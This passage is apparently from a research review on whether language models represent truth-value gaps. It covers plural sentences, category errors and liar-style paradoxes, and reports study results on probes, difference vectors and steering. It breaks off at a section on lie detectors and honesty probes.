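|---|---|---|
| Three of five are red | The hearts were red | neither |
| Three of five are red | The hearts weren't red | neither |
| Three of five are red | All the hearts were red | false |
| Three of five are red | Not all the hearts were red | true |
| Three of five are red | Some of the hearts were red | true |
| All are red | The hearts were red | true |
| All are red | The hearts weren't red | false |
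| All are red | Some of the hearts were red | true |
| None are red | The hearts were red | false |
| None are red | The hearts weren't red | true |

The first two rows test for the gap, and the other eight are controls. The researchers avoided the label "unknown" because the model has all the facts. They also left out verbs like "gathered", which apply to a group as a whole rather than to each member.

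The study covered seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the basic prompt, each model had to act as "a strict logician" and answer "True", "False" or "Neither". On the controls, the models were right at least 96% of the time about "All the hearts were red" in mixed groups and at least 99% of the time about "Not all the hearts were red".

The gap itself was much harder. On average, the models called both plural sentences "neither" in only 5% of scenarios. These are the percentages for each model:

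| Model | Both "neither" | Positive "neither", negated "false" | Both "false" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 35 | 54 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 2 | 63 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 38 | 58 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1 | 50 | 10 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6 | 30 | 26 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 68 | 7 | 10 |
| GLM-4-9B | 8 | 9 | 51 | 32 |

The models called the negated sentence false in 84% of cases and "neither" in only 8%. They called the positive sentence "neither" in 40% of cases, far below the expected 100% but far above the rate for the controls, which stayed under 2% in every condition. So the models treated "The hearts were red" differently from "All the hearts were red", even though the facts were the same.

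Nakshbandi and colleagues suggest that models treat the negated sentence as "None of the hearts were red", which a single red heart refutes. Models may instead treat the positive sentence as partly true.

Models accepted the positive sentence in 25% of cases when all but one member of the group had the property, but in only 9% when about half did. People show a similar tolerance for exceptions. Models also accepted sentences about actions more often (23%) than sentences about properties such as colour (2%). The researchers suggest this reflects how people report events, since "The audience laughed" does not usually mean that every person did.

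### Rules, reasoning and lists

Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three ways of helping the models. One prompt stated the rule, including that both plural sentences are neither true nor false when only some members have the property. Another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third told the model to go through the group member by member before answering. These are the average percentages of scenarios:

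| Prompt | Both "neither" | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 38 |
| Rule stated | 11 | 53 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 55 |
| Members listed | 14 | 32 |

Stating the rule raised the share of scenarios in which Yi-1.5-9B called both sentences "neither" from 1% to 56%. But Llama-3.1-8B called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%, even though the rule gave the right answer. It may have used the fact that neither sentence is true but not the fact that neither is false.

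No model recognised the gap in more than 3% of scenarios when it reasoned step by step. Listing the members gave the best average result but made some models less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the gap in 29% of scenarios, up from 2%, but its accuracy on the control sentences, which were plural sentences about uniform groups, fell from 100% to 79%. DeepSeek-7B got all four control sentences right in only 10 of the 100 scenarios.

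These results show that small models are bad at applying a three-valued rule in their answers. They are weaker evidence about whether the models represent the gap at all, since a prompt can change a model's answer without changing much about how the model represents the sentence.

### Do models turn "not true" into "false"?

Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that models understand when plural sentences are true but then wrongly treat every sentence that is not true as false. Their evidence is the models' step-by-step reasoning. When models called the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it with a word like "all". For example, one model restated the sentence as a claim that all the cows are in the barn, and concluded that it was false because one cow was not. When models called the negated sentence false, 48% of their explanations restated it as a claim about none of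 the group, but this share ranged from 94% for Llama-3.1-8B to 1% for Yi-1.5-9B.

The restatements do fit the conditions under which the two sentences are true. But if a model takes "The cows are in the barn" to mean "All the cows are in the barn", then "false" is the correct answer to the sentence as the model understands it. The model would have made no mistake in assigning a truth value. The same answers are also correct on several ordinary two-valued readings, applied to a mixed group:

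| Reading of "the hearts" | The hearts were red | The hearts weren't red |
|---|---|---|
| Plural with a gap | neither | neither |
| "All the hearts", with "not" applied to each heart | false | false |
| "All the hearts", with "not" applied to the whole sentence | false | true |
| "Some of the hearts", with "not" applied to the whole sentence | true | false |

In four of the seven models, the most common pattern is to call both sentences false. This matches the second row exactly and also fits Bar-Lev's view of the positive sentence. Researchers could test whether the plural sentence has a truth-value gap by asking, when only some of the hearts were red, whether it is false that the hearts were red. The right answer is "no" if the sentence has a gap and "yes" on the two-valued reading.

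The direct answers suggest that the models do not simply read "the hearts" as "all the hearts", because they often called the positive sentence "neither" but almost never did so for the sentence with "all". When they reasoned step by step, the average rate of "neither" for the positive sentence fell from 40% to 18%. The reasoning may have led the models to substitute "all", instead of revealing a substitution they had already made. The question in the prompt, whether "all, some, or none" of the group had the property, probably encouraged this. Nakshbandi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the possibility that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

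The comparison with people is also uncertain, partly because nobody has given people the same items and the same "strict logician" instructions as the models. In a 2015 study by Lyn Tieu, Manuel Križ and Emmanuel Chemla, 23 of 25 adults rejected both the positive and the negated sentence about a mixed group. The models rejected both in 61 to 97% of scenarios, if "neither" counts as a rejection. But a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish adults who think the sentences are neither true nor false from those who think both are false. In other experiments, adults often called such sentences neither completely true nor completely false. Some adults also accept the negated sentence, as Mistral-7B did in 28% of scenarios. Some young children read "the" as "some", and this reading may also explain why Yi-1.5-9B accepted 39% of the positive sentences.

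All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than current leading models, which may do much better. The items are in English and follow a few templates that explicitly state the make-up of the group. With a real medical report, a model would often have to infer it from the text.

### Looking for the plural gap in hidden states

Nakshbandi and colleagues ask in their full title whether models "represent" truth-value gaps, but they tested only the models' answers and written reasoning. A model's hidden states could separate the plural sentences from falsehoods even though the model calls both false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found this kind of mismatch between hidden states and answers for statements about invented cities in Llama-3.1-8B, which Nakshbandi and colleagues also tested.

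The items are well suited to an internal test because the controls use the same groups and predicates. Researchers could train a truth probe on the eight control conditions and apply it to the two plural sentences about mixed groups. They would also need to add the sentence "None of the hearts were red", which is plainly false when three of the five are red. If "The hearts weren't red" had nearly the same hidden state as this added sentence, the model would probably be treating the plural sentence as an ordinary falsehood.

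If the plural sentences instead had a direction of their own, researchers would have to check that it did not just mark mixed groups. They could test it on "Not all the hearts were red", which is true of the same mixed group. Steering could show whether the model uses the direction. If it does, adding the direction to the model's activations for "All the hearts were red" should make it more likely to answer "neither", although the right answer is "false".

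## Category errors

"The number seven is asleep" is odd because numbers are not the kind of thing that sleeps, rather than because we lack some fact. Philosophers call such sentences category errors or category mistakes. Researchers have compared models' hidden states for these sentences with those for other sentences, but they were studying whether models represent what is possible, rather than what is true. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for plural claims.

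### Category errors, impossible events and falsehoods

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", pointed out that "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense but "Saturday is in bed" does not, and concluded that people and days belong to different categories. In 1957, Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless.

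Category errors are hard to define precisely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor identifies them by their resemblance to clear examples. She also considers the idea that a category error gives something a property that only things of another category can have. Because only odd numbers are odd, that definition would include "Two is odd," which is an ordinary falsehood. Researchers who have to label sentences therefore have no rule for the difficult cases.

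Category errors differ from physical impossibilities, necessary falsehoods and ordinary falsehoods. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" describes something that the laws of physics rule out, but we can imagine a world with different laws where it happens. No change in those laws would let someone bake a cake inside a sigh. "2 + 2 = 5" is false in every possible world, but nobody would call it meaningless. "Paris is in Spain" is false but could have been true, since the border could have ended up further north.

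### What is wrong with "The number two is green"?

Many linguists and philosophers think that category errors are meaningless. This fits most people's first reaction, and it would explain what sets category errors apart, because perhaps no other grammatical sentences lack a meaning. But "The thing I am thinking about is green" is an ordinary remark if the speaker has a pen in mind and a category error if the speaker has the number two in mind, even though the words mean the same in both cases. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush was pregnant" also makes sense, which is hard to explain if "her toothbrush was pregnant" means nothing.

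The view that a category error is meaningful but neither true nor false handles these examples but has trouble with compound sentences. "Something is green" is obviously true, but "something" can refer to numbers as well as leaves, so weak Kleene logic would make the sentence neither true nor false. Strong Kleene logic and supervaluation avoid this result, but they count "The number two is green and Lisbon is the capital of France" as false, although it sounds as odd as its first half. Williamson's argument against truth-value gaps also applies directly to the view that category errors are meaningful but neither true nor false, because its supporters accept that these sentences make claims. The argument does not apply to the view that they are meaningless.

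W. V. Quine dismissed the charge that category errors are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If they are plainly false, bivalence holds, and they sound odd because they are so obviously untrue. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously untrue and does not sound odd in the same way. "The temperature in London is either green or zero degrees" also sounds wrong, even though on this view its truth depends on the weather, so it is neither obviously true nor obviously false.

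Magidor also discusses the idea that "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. This explains why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as bad as "The number two is green", and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much better. The account predicts how category errors behave in compound sentences better than its rivals do. However, it treats category errors much like other failed presuppositions, such as the one in "The king of France is bald", so it has trouble explaining why they seem so much stranger. It also leaves the truth value open, so someone can accept it and still call "The number two is green" false, as Magidor does.

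The negation-pair test can partly show which of these views a model's representations fit, because "The number two is not green" is true only if "The number two is green" is plainly false.

### Why sentence probability is a poor guide

The sentences in the main experiments come from *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. They wrote sets of sentences that differ only in their endings:

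| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | Someone chilled a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Someone chilled a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Someone chilled a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | Someone chilled a drink using yesterday |

The "inconceivable" sentences are category errors. Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that people readily distinguish them from the impossible ones, despite giving both almost no chance of happening. So likelihood does not seem to explain the difference.

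Language models assign a probability to every sentence, and on average these probabilities follow the order in the table. A sentence's score is usually the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Many things besides plausibility affect this score. Long sentences and rare words lower it, and words that often appear together raise it. Kauf et al. (2023) found that the scores reflected both plausibility and surface features, and that they generalized poorly to sentences that said the same thing in different words.

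A model can assign a higher probability to a category error than to a sentence that is merely unusual. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is a category error, since microscopes do not fund anything. It can still be more probable than "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" because "microscope" is more closely related to science than "traveler" is. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares ordinary sentences with ungrammatical ones and with several kinds of odd but grammatical ones in eight models, and reaches a similar conclusion about grammar.

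### How difference vectors work

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, asked whether hidden states separate the four categories better than probabilities do. Their method resembles the mean-difference probe but uses matched pairs:

1. Take two sentences that differ only in their ending and belong to different categories.
2. Run each through the model and save the hidden state at the final full stop.
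3. Subtract one state from the other.
4. Average the results over all the pairs for those two categories.

The researchers call the average a modal difference vector ("modal" refers to what is possible or necessary). The four categories form six pairs, so each model has six vectors. For each vector, the researchers chose the layer that worked best on sentence pairs not used to compute it. To classify a new pair, they project both sentences onto the vector and check which scores higher.

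Here is an example with invented hidden states of two numbers. The bridge comes from an illustration by Lepori and colleagues.

| Ending | Category | Hidden state | Score on (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chilled a drink using ice | probable | (5, 2) | 19 |
| chilled a drink using fire | impossible | (1, 1) | 5 |
| built a bridge out of steel | probable | (8, 6) | 36 |
| built a bridge out of soup | impossible | (6, 3) | 24 |
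| baked a cake inside an oven | probable | (2, 1) | 8 |
| baked a cake inside a freezer | impossible | (1, 0) | 3 |

The differences for the drink and the bridge are (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). The vector ranks the new pair, the cakes, correctly, as it does the other two pairs. But the soup bridge scores 24, more than the drink with ice and the cake in the oven, so no threshold could separate the probable sentences from the impossible ones. High accuracy on pairs therefore shows that a model registers a difference between two similar sentences, but not that it places either in a category.

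### Results on new kinds of sentence

The study covered 11 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest had 13 billion parameters. Lepori and colleagues built all the vectors from the *Shades of Zero* sentences, then tested them on three other datasets.

In *Shades of Zero*, the impossible events break laws of physics, and the category errors put something abstract, such as a sigh, where the verb needs a physical object. One of the new datasets contains biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings. The other two contain category errors that confuse living and lifeless things, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". A vector that only detected abstract nouns would miss this error, because a laptop is a physical object.

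In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random directions and the directions along which the hidden states of ordinary text vary most. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events, compared with 50% for guessing.

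Some of the test pairs were deliberately difficult. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a method that ignores word order cannot separate them. Difference vectors and sentence probability both did well on these pairs. On pairs like the one with the traveler and the microscope, the vectors still did well, but sentence probability was systematically wrong.

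None of the three new datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences. The tests therefore show that category errors can be separated from probable and improbable events on new material, but the evidence that they can be separated from impossible events comes only from the original sentences. In those, the category errors end with words like "sigh" and "yesterday", and the impossible events end with words like "freezer" and "fire", so a direction for abstract nouns would also separate the two.

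The researchers' attempt to interpret the vector fits this worry. Across 2,000 varied sentences that people had rated, scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture and how strongly it suggested physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people might use imagination to tell the inconceivable from the impossible. A simpler explanation is that physical things are easier to picture than abstract ones. Testing "Someone let out a sigh" would help decide between these explanations, because the sentence makes sense but ends with an abstract noun.

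### Model size and the order of learning

The six models below 2 billion parameters did worse on every comparison. For probable events and category errors, sentence probability outperformed the difference vector. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction that reliably covers both kinds of category error, the cake in the sigh and the laptop that buys a teacher. This resembles the arrangement in which each kind of gap has its own direction, except that here the two kinds are both category errors. The larger models seem to have a more general representation.

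The threshold may not depend entirely on size. Four of the six small models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and had much less training than the others.

Lepori and colleagues also looked at when each distinction appears, using saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. The order was:

1. category errors and everything else
2. probable and impossible events
3. probable and improbable events
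4. improbable and impossible events

The same order appeared from small models to large ones and from early layers to later ones. Category errors may come first because they are easy to recognize from word patterns alone. Verbs like "buy" usually follow words for people, and a model can learn this without learning anything about truth or possibility. If so, the early separation is weak evidence that models represent category errors as lacking a truth value.

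### Human judgments and steering

The pair test cannot show whether a model places a single sentence in a category, but a comparison with people comes closer. Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence on three of the vectors and fitted a logistic regression to predict how people would classify it, always leaving out the sentence they were predicting. These examples use Gemma-2-9B. The figures are the share of adults who called each event possible, and the predictions of that share:

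| Someone is about to... | People | From difference vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors did better than probability in general, not only on these examples. They also captured where people disagree, as with five days without sleep, for which the prediction falls between those for the clear cases.

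This test also bears on whether the four categories are points on one scale of oddness. If they were, a single vector would contain all the useful information. For the *Shades of Zero* sentences, removing any one of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse, which suggests that the categories differ along more than one dimension. This evidence is not conclusive, because three noisy measurements of the same scale would also work better than two.

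To steer Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers gave them 30 unfinished sentences and added a difference vector, multiplied by five, to the hidden states at every position. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible produced "new song" and "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile" and "good thing". Some other attempts failed, as when Llama was steered towards the inconceivable but still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" and "club".

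On average, the unsteered models assigned lower probability to the steered continuations as the steering moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary, because they compared steering only with no steering, and a large push in a random direction might also produce low-probability text. They also did not test whether steering changes how a model describes a sentence, for example by making it call the sentence nonsensical instead of false.

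### Are these vectors related to truth?

None of these datasets was designed to include ordinary falsehoods like "Paris is in Spain", so the vectors cannot show whether models represent category errors differently from such falsehoods. But some of the sentences may differ in truth value. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is almost certainly true, because among billions of people somebody must have done it, while the sentence about fire is false. The vector for improbable and impossible events could therefore partly be a truth direction, and the vector for impossible events and category errors may be the closest thing so far to a comparison between falsehoods and sentences that may lack a truth value.

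Nobody seems to have compared these vectors with a truth direction. In the closest work, *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave a small Gemma 3 model 85 prompts about contradictions, paradoxes, conceptual puzzles and coherent situations. The model chose the correct label out of four only 55% of the time and called 58 of the prompts paradoxes, including about half of the coherent ones. A probe separated coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only length or wording. The model seems to distinguish coherent prompts from the rest more easily than it identifies the type of problem.

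Lee has since retitled the paper *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. If the title's claim is right, the model does not represent impossibility as merely an extreme form of falsehood. The experiment with 85 prompts cannot show this because it had no separate group of ordinary falsehoods. Different directions can also overlap a good deal.

Category errors might also trigger a general signal for badly formed text, but the evidence for such a signal is poor. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searched six models for features that respond to broken grammar rules and found none that responded to violations of every kind of rule. It did not test category errors, though.

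A direct test could use sentences like these:

| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| Someone has baked a cake in an oven | true |
| Someone has baked a cake on the Moon | false but possible |
| Someone has baked a cake in a freezer | impossible |
| Someone has baked a cake in a sigh | category error |

Researchers could score all four with a truth probe trained on ordinary statements. If the last three scored equally low, the model would be grouping category errors with falsehoods along the truth direction, even if another direction separated them. Researchers could then score the negations. "Nobody has ever baked a cake on the Moon" is true and should score high. If "Nobody has ever baked a cake in a sigh" scored just as high, the result would fit the view that category errors are false. It would equally fit the view that they lack a truth value, if the negation is exclusion negation, which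 is true whenever the negated statement is not true. A low score would be hard to reconcile with the view that category errors are false, provided that the probe handled the other negations correctly.

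## Sentences that refer to their own truth

If "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. This is the liar paradox, and many philosophers respond by denying that the sentence has a truth value. The sentence is not a category error, because sentences are the kind of thing that can be false. It also contains no unfamiliar names or vague words, so missing information cannot explain the problem.

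### The liar and the truth-teller

"This sentence is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller, has the opposite problem. It can be called true or false without contradiction, and no fact favours either answer.

Self-reference alone does not prevent a sentence from having a truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is false because it contains five.

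The wording of a sentence doesn't always show whether it is paradoxical. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) imagines that Jones says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Normally anyone could check this by counting. But suppose that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are half true and half false, that Nixon also says "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Whether most of Nixon's assertions are false then depends on his remark about Jones, so Jones's claim is true if and only if it is false.

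Allowing truth-value gaps does not automatically solve the paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has no truth value, then it is not true, so it seems to be true after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* points out that giving up the law of excluded middle is not enough, because another version of the argument does not use that law. In that version, assuming that the sentence is true leads to the conclusion that it is not true. The sentence is therefore not true, which implies that it is true.

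The liar, "This sentence is false", also complicates the negation-pair test. Its apparent negation, "This sentence is not false", refers to itself rather than to the liar, and it behaves like the truth-teller. Researchers would have to name the liar, for example L, and compare "L is false" with "L is not false".

### Kripke's construction

Kripke explains how people could learn to use the word "true" for sentences that themselves contain it. The process has three steps:

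1. Start with every claim about truth or falsity undecided.
2. Evaluate all the sentences, using a logic that allows gaps, such as strong Kleene logic. Some will come out true or false.
3. Use these results to decide claims about the truth of those sentences, then evaluate everything again. Repeat until nothing changes.

Here is how it treats six sentences:

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later |
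|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Snow is white | true | true | true |
| 2. Sentence 1 is true | undecided | true | true |
| 3. Sentence 2 is false | undecided | undecided | false |
| 4. Sentence 4 is false | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 5. Sentence 5 is true | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 6. Sentence 4 is true, or snow is white | true | true | true |

A sentence that gains a truth value keeps it in every later round, so the process must eventually reach a point where no new sentences gain one. Kripke calls this a fixed point. Sentences that have a truth value there are "grounded", and the rest, including the liar and the truth-teller, are "ungrounded".

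Kripke separates the liar from the truth-teller by changing the starting point. The process runs without conflict whether we begin by declaring the truth-teller true or false. The liar cannot have a truth value at any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence.

Kripke insists that "undefined" is not a third truth value. Following Strawson, he treats an ungrounded sentence as meaningful but failing to make a statement. If a model worked similarly, its hidden states for the liar sentence might only lack the signals for true and false, with no distinctive direction of their own.

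One drawback of the theory is that someone who has learned "true" by this process cannot say "The truth-teller is not true" to report that the truth-teller is ungrounded, because that sentence is undecided too.

### Three speakers with one consistent solution

Some groups of statements never settle even though only one combination of truth values fits them. Suppose that three people each say one thing:

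- A says: "At least one of B's and C's statements is true."
- B says: "A's statement is true."
- C says: "A's statement is false."

If A's statement were false, C's would be true, and that would make A's statement true. So A's statement must be true, which makes B's true and C's false.

Kripke's process with strong Kleene logic never reaches this solution. A's statement can't get a truth value until B's and C's have theirs, and neither of those can get one until A's does, so every round leaves all three undecided. People solve the puzzle by supposing that A's statement is false and finding a contradiction, which the process does not do.

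These statements are ungrounded but not paradoxical, and the only truth values they can be given are (true, true, false). Whether they count as gaps depends on the details of the theory. Kripke also describes a version based on supervaluation, in which exactly one of a statement and its negation is true on every filling. B's and C's statements are negations of each other, so A's statement is true on every filling and gets its truth value in the first round.

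### Do models mistake circles for contradictions?

In *Phantom Paradoxes* (originally titled *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*), Bae (2026) tested how four open models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters handle circular systems of sentences. A "phantom paradox" is a system that has a solution but that a model calls contradictory.

The main comparison uses 56 circular systems that each have exactly one solution. Each prompt contained a question about one statement, four possible answers (true, false, underdetermined and inconsistent), and an instruction to use ordinary two-valued logic. Under that logic, every statement in the 56 systems is true or false, so the main results are not about truth-value gaps. The full set of 144 systems also includes 36 that are contradictory and 36 that leave the answer open.

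Bae compared the circular systems with two other versions of the same problems. One breaks the circle by replacing some references with fixed truth values taken from the solution. The other keeps the logic but removes all talk of truth. The three speakers could become:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | B's or C's statement is true | A's statement is true | A's statement is false |
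| Circle removed | B's statement is true, or a fixed falsehood is | A fixed truth is true | A's statement is false |
| No talk of truth | Lamp A is on exactly when lamp B or C is | Lamp B is on exactly when lamp A is | Lamp C is on exactly when lamp A is off |

With the circle removed, B's statement settles first, then A's, then C's. These are the percentages of answers that wrongly reported a contradiction:

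| Model | Circular | Circle removed | No talk of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4 | 43.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Average | 45.3 | 14.3 | 8.9 |

On average, the models reported contradictions 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for the versions without a circle.

Self-referential text is rare, and models tend to do worse on text to which they assign low probability. Before collecting answers, Bae therefore looked for non-circular problems of similar length to which each model assigned about the same probability as the circular ones. The effect persisted with these controls. Bae found matches for at least 131 of the 144 circular systems for three of the models, but only 26 for Qwen.

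Difficulty does not fully explain the effect either. The models seldom called the problems without talk of truth contradictory, even though they answered only 18% of them correctly, compared with 32% of the circular ones. This comparison has a weakness, because models rarely report contradictions in problems of that kind even when they should. In a separate set of eight ordinary logic problems with no solution, the four models together identified the lack of a solution in 3 of 32 answers. The versions with the circle removed avoid that weakness, but they are much easier, and the models answered 72% of them correctly.

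All the circular systems in the main set also fail to settle, so the results cannot show whether circularity or the failure to settle causes the models' errors. A circular system can settle, however. If B instead says "A's statement is true, or snow is white", the system is still circular and has the same solution, but B's statement settles at once and the others follow. If models called this version contradictory just as often, circular wording would be the more likely cause.

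A separate set of 64 natural-language items does include liar and truth-teller sentences. In that set, the models' verdicts varied with whether a sentence was grounded, even among self-referential sentences. This is some evidence that it matters whether a sentence's truth value fails to settle, but the set is small.

### Reading the right answer from hidden states

Bae also checked whether the models' hidden states contained the right answer before the models started to write. Bae computed the truth direction by applying the mean-difference method to 128 arithmetic statements, and used it only at layers where it separated true from false arithmetic with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Bae read the hidden state at the end of each question.

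In the non-circular versions, the direction separated problems whose answer was "true" from those whose answer was "false" with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the model. In the circular versions, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.51, about chance. These results alone do not establish that models report a contradiction because they cannot find the truth value.

Two results count against this. Bae divided the problems by how many rounds the circle-free version needs to settle the statement in question. The internal difference is how much more strongly the hidden states pointed to the right answer in the circle-free version, in standard deviations:

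| Rounds needed | Problems | Internal difference | Extra contradiction reports for circular version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 | 0.61 | 31.0 points |
| Two to four | 29 | 0.03 | 31.0 points |

The internal difference disappears in the multi-step problems, but the models still report contradictions more often, by the same margin. Bae split the problems this way after the main analysis, so the finding needs confirmation. In the problems that don't mention truth, the models were far less likely to report a contradiction than in the circular systems, but the right answer was not clearly more readable.

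An answer may be present in the model even if it cannot be read along one truth direction. Truth directions transfer unevenly between tasks, and the model might represent the answer in another form or work it out while writing its reasoning. Bae did not change any hidden states, so the study cannot show what causes the wrong verdicts.

The models process circular systems differently from the circle-free versions. Within each model, a classifier using 15 internal measurements distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. But when Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, the AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.98. The classifier may also have detected the fixed truth values in the circle-free versions, in which case its results would be weak evidence of how a model represents circular truth.

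### Internal responses to the liar itself

The first version of Bae's paper tested liar sentences more directly, using 106 measurements of each model's computations on 300 prompts. Bae grouped liar sentences with other prompts that never resolve, such as endless chains of reference, and compared this group with harmless self-reference like "This sentence has five words". The two groups differed significantly in 281 of 397 combinations of measurement and model. When Bae compared the first group with difficult reasoning that has an answer, only 56 combinations showed a significant difference. Much of the apparent response to paradox may therefore be a response to difficulty.

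In the earlier version of the paper, the clearest sign of paradox was that attention seemed to spread more widely. In the revised paper, Bae compared circular systems with their circle-free counterparts, and a related measure of attention moved slightly in the opposite direction. The original finding may therefore have depended on the choice of prompts.

Bae also compared 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "This sentence is false" and "That sentence is false". Only 42 of 387 combinations differed significantly. But "That sentence is false" also seems to lack a truth value if "that sentence" refers to nothing, so these pairs may compare one gap with another. A better set would include grounded sentences of the same form:

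| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| This sentence is English | true |
| This sentence is French | false |
| This sentence is false | paradoxical |
| This sentence is true | ungrounded, but not paradoxical |

If the model's representations of the liar and the truth-teller were similar to each other and differed from those of both grounded sentences, the model might be representing ungroundedness. Researchers would still have to control for familiarity, because the liar is famous and many texts that quote it also call it a paradox. They could use newly written circular examples, in which named speakers call each other's statements true or false.

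### A sentence that defeats its own probe

In a blog post, Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, uses a relative of the liar to argue that no probe can label every statement correctly. The sentence is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." A probe has only two options:

- If it labels the sentence false, the sentence is true, so the label is wrong.
- If it labels the sentence true, the sentence is false, so the label is wrong.

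The argument applies to any probe, linear or not, however much data it was trained on. It requires only a language in which people can describe the probe and its output, such as English. A contradiction follows only if we assume that the probe is always right, though Jansma calls the result a paradox. Otherwise, the sentence has an ordinary truth value, which anyone can find by running the probe.

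The argument is modelled on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Arithmetic can describe its own sentences if each sentence has a code number. The theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* gives a short proof, which runs roughly as follows in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020):

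1. Suppose that there is such a formula, and call it True.
2. A result called the diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence λ that holds if and only if True does not apply to λ's code.
3. By the first step, True applies to λ's code if and only if λ holds.
4. So λ holds if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction.

In Jansma's argument, the probe takes the place of the formula.

Truth scores between 0 and 1 help with the ordinary liar sentence but do not avoid the problem in every case. If "This sentence is not true" is true to degree x, it should also be true to degree 1 − x, which gives x = 0.5. However, "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

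Adding a third label, "neither", does not help either. If the probe labels the sentence "The probe does not label this sentence true" as "neither", the sentence is true, so that label is also wrong. If the probe abstains, it gives no wrong label, but it fails to label a true sentence as true.

Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe truth only in the languages below it. Kripke objects that everyday speech does not work this way. Suppose that Nixon's aide Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. In a hierarchy, at most one of them can speak from the higher level, so they cannot both be talking about each other. Yet both claims may have clear truth values. If Dean has said one other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. Separate levels are more practical for probes, because a second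 probe could correctly label a sentence about the first.

Jansma tried the argument on a probe trained on 120 sentences for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe labelled 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and handled harmless self-reference such as "This sentence is written in English". Its scores for sentences about its own output varied widely, with no clear pattern. This is only a small demonstration, and the language model had no information about the probe's output.

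The argument guarantees an error only on sentences specially built to refer to the probe, so it makes almost no difference for ordinary statements, such as claims about cities or medicines. Jansma still considers probes useful and notes that Tarski's theorem has not seriously held back mathematics. When a probe mislabels "Paris is not in Japan", the cause is its training data or the choice of layer, and researchers can fix both.

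## What this means for lie detectors and honesty probes

A lie detector for language models must handle everything a model writes, including stories, vague descriptions and answers to questions with false premises. Whether it should flag a statement that is neither true nor false depends partly on what counts as a lie.

### What counts as a lie

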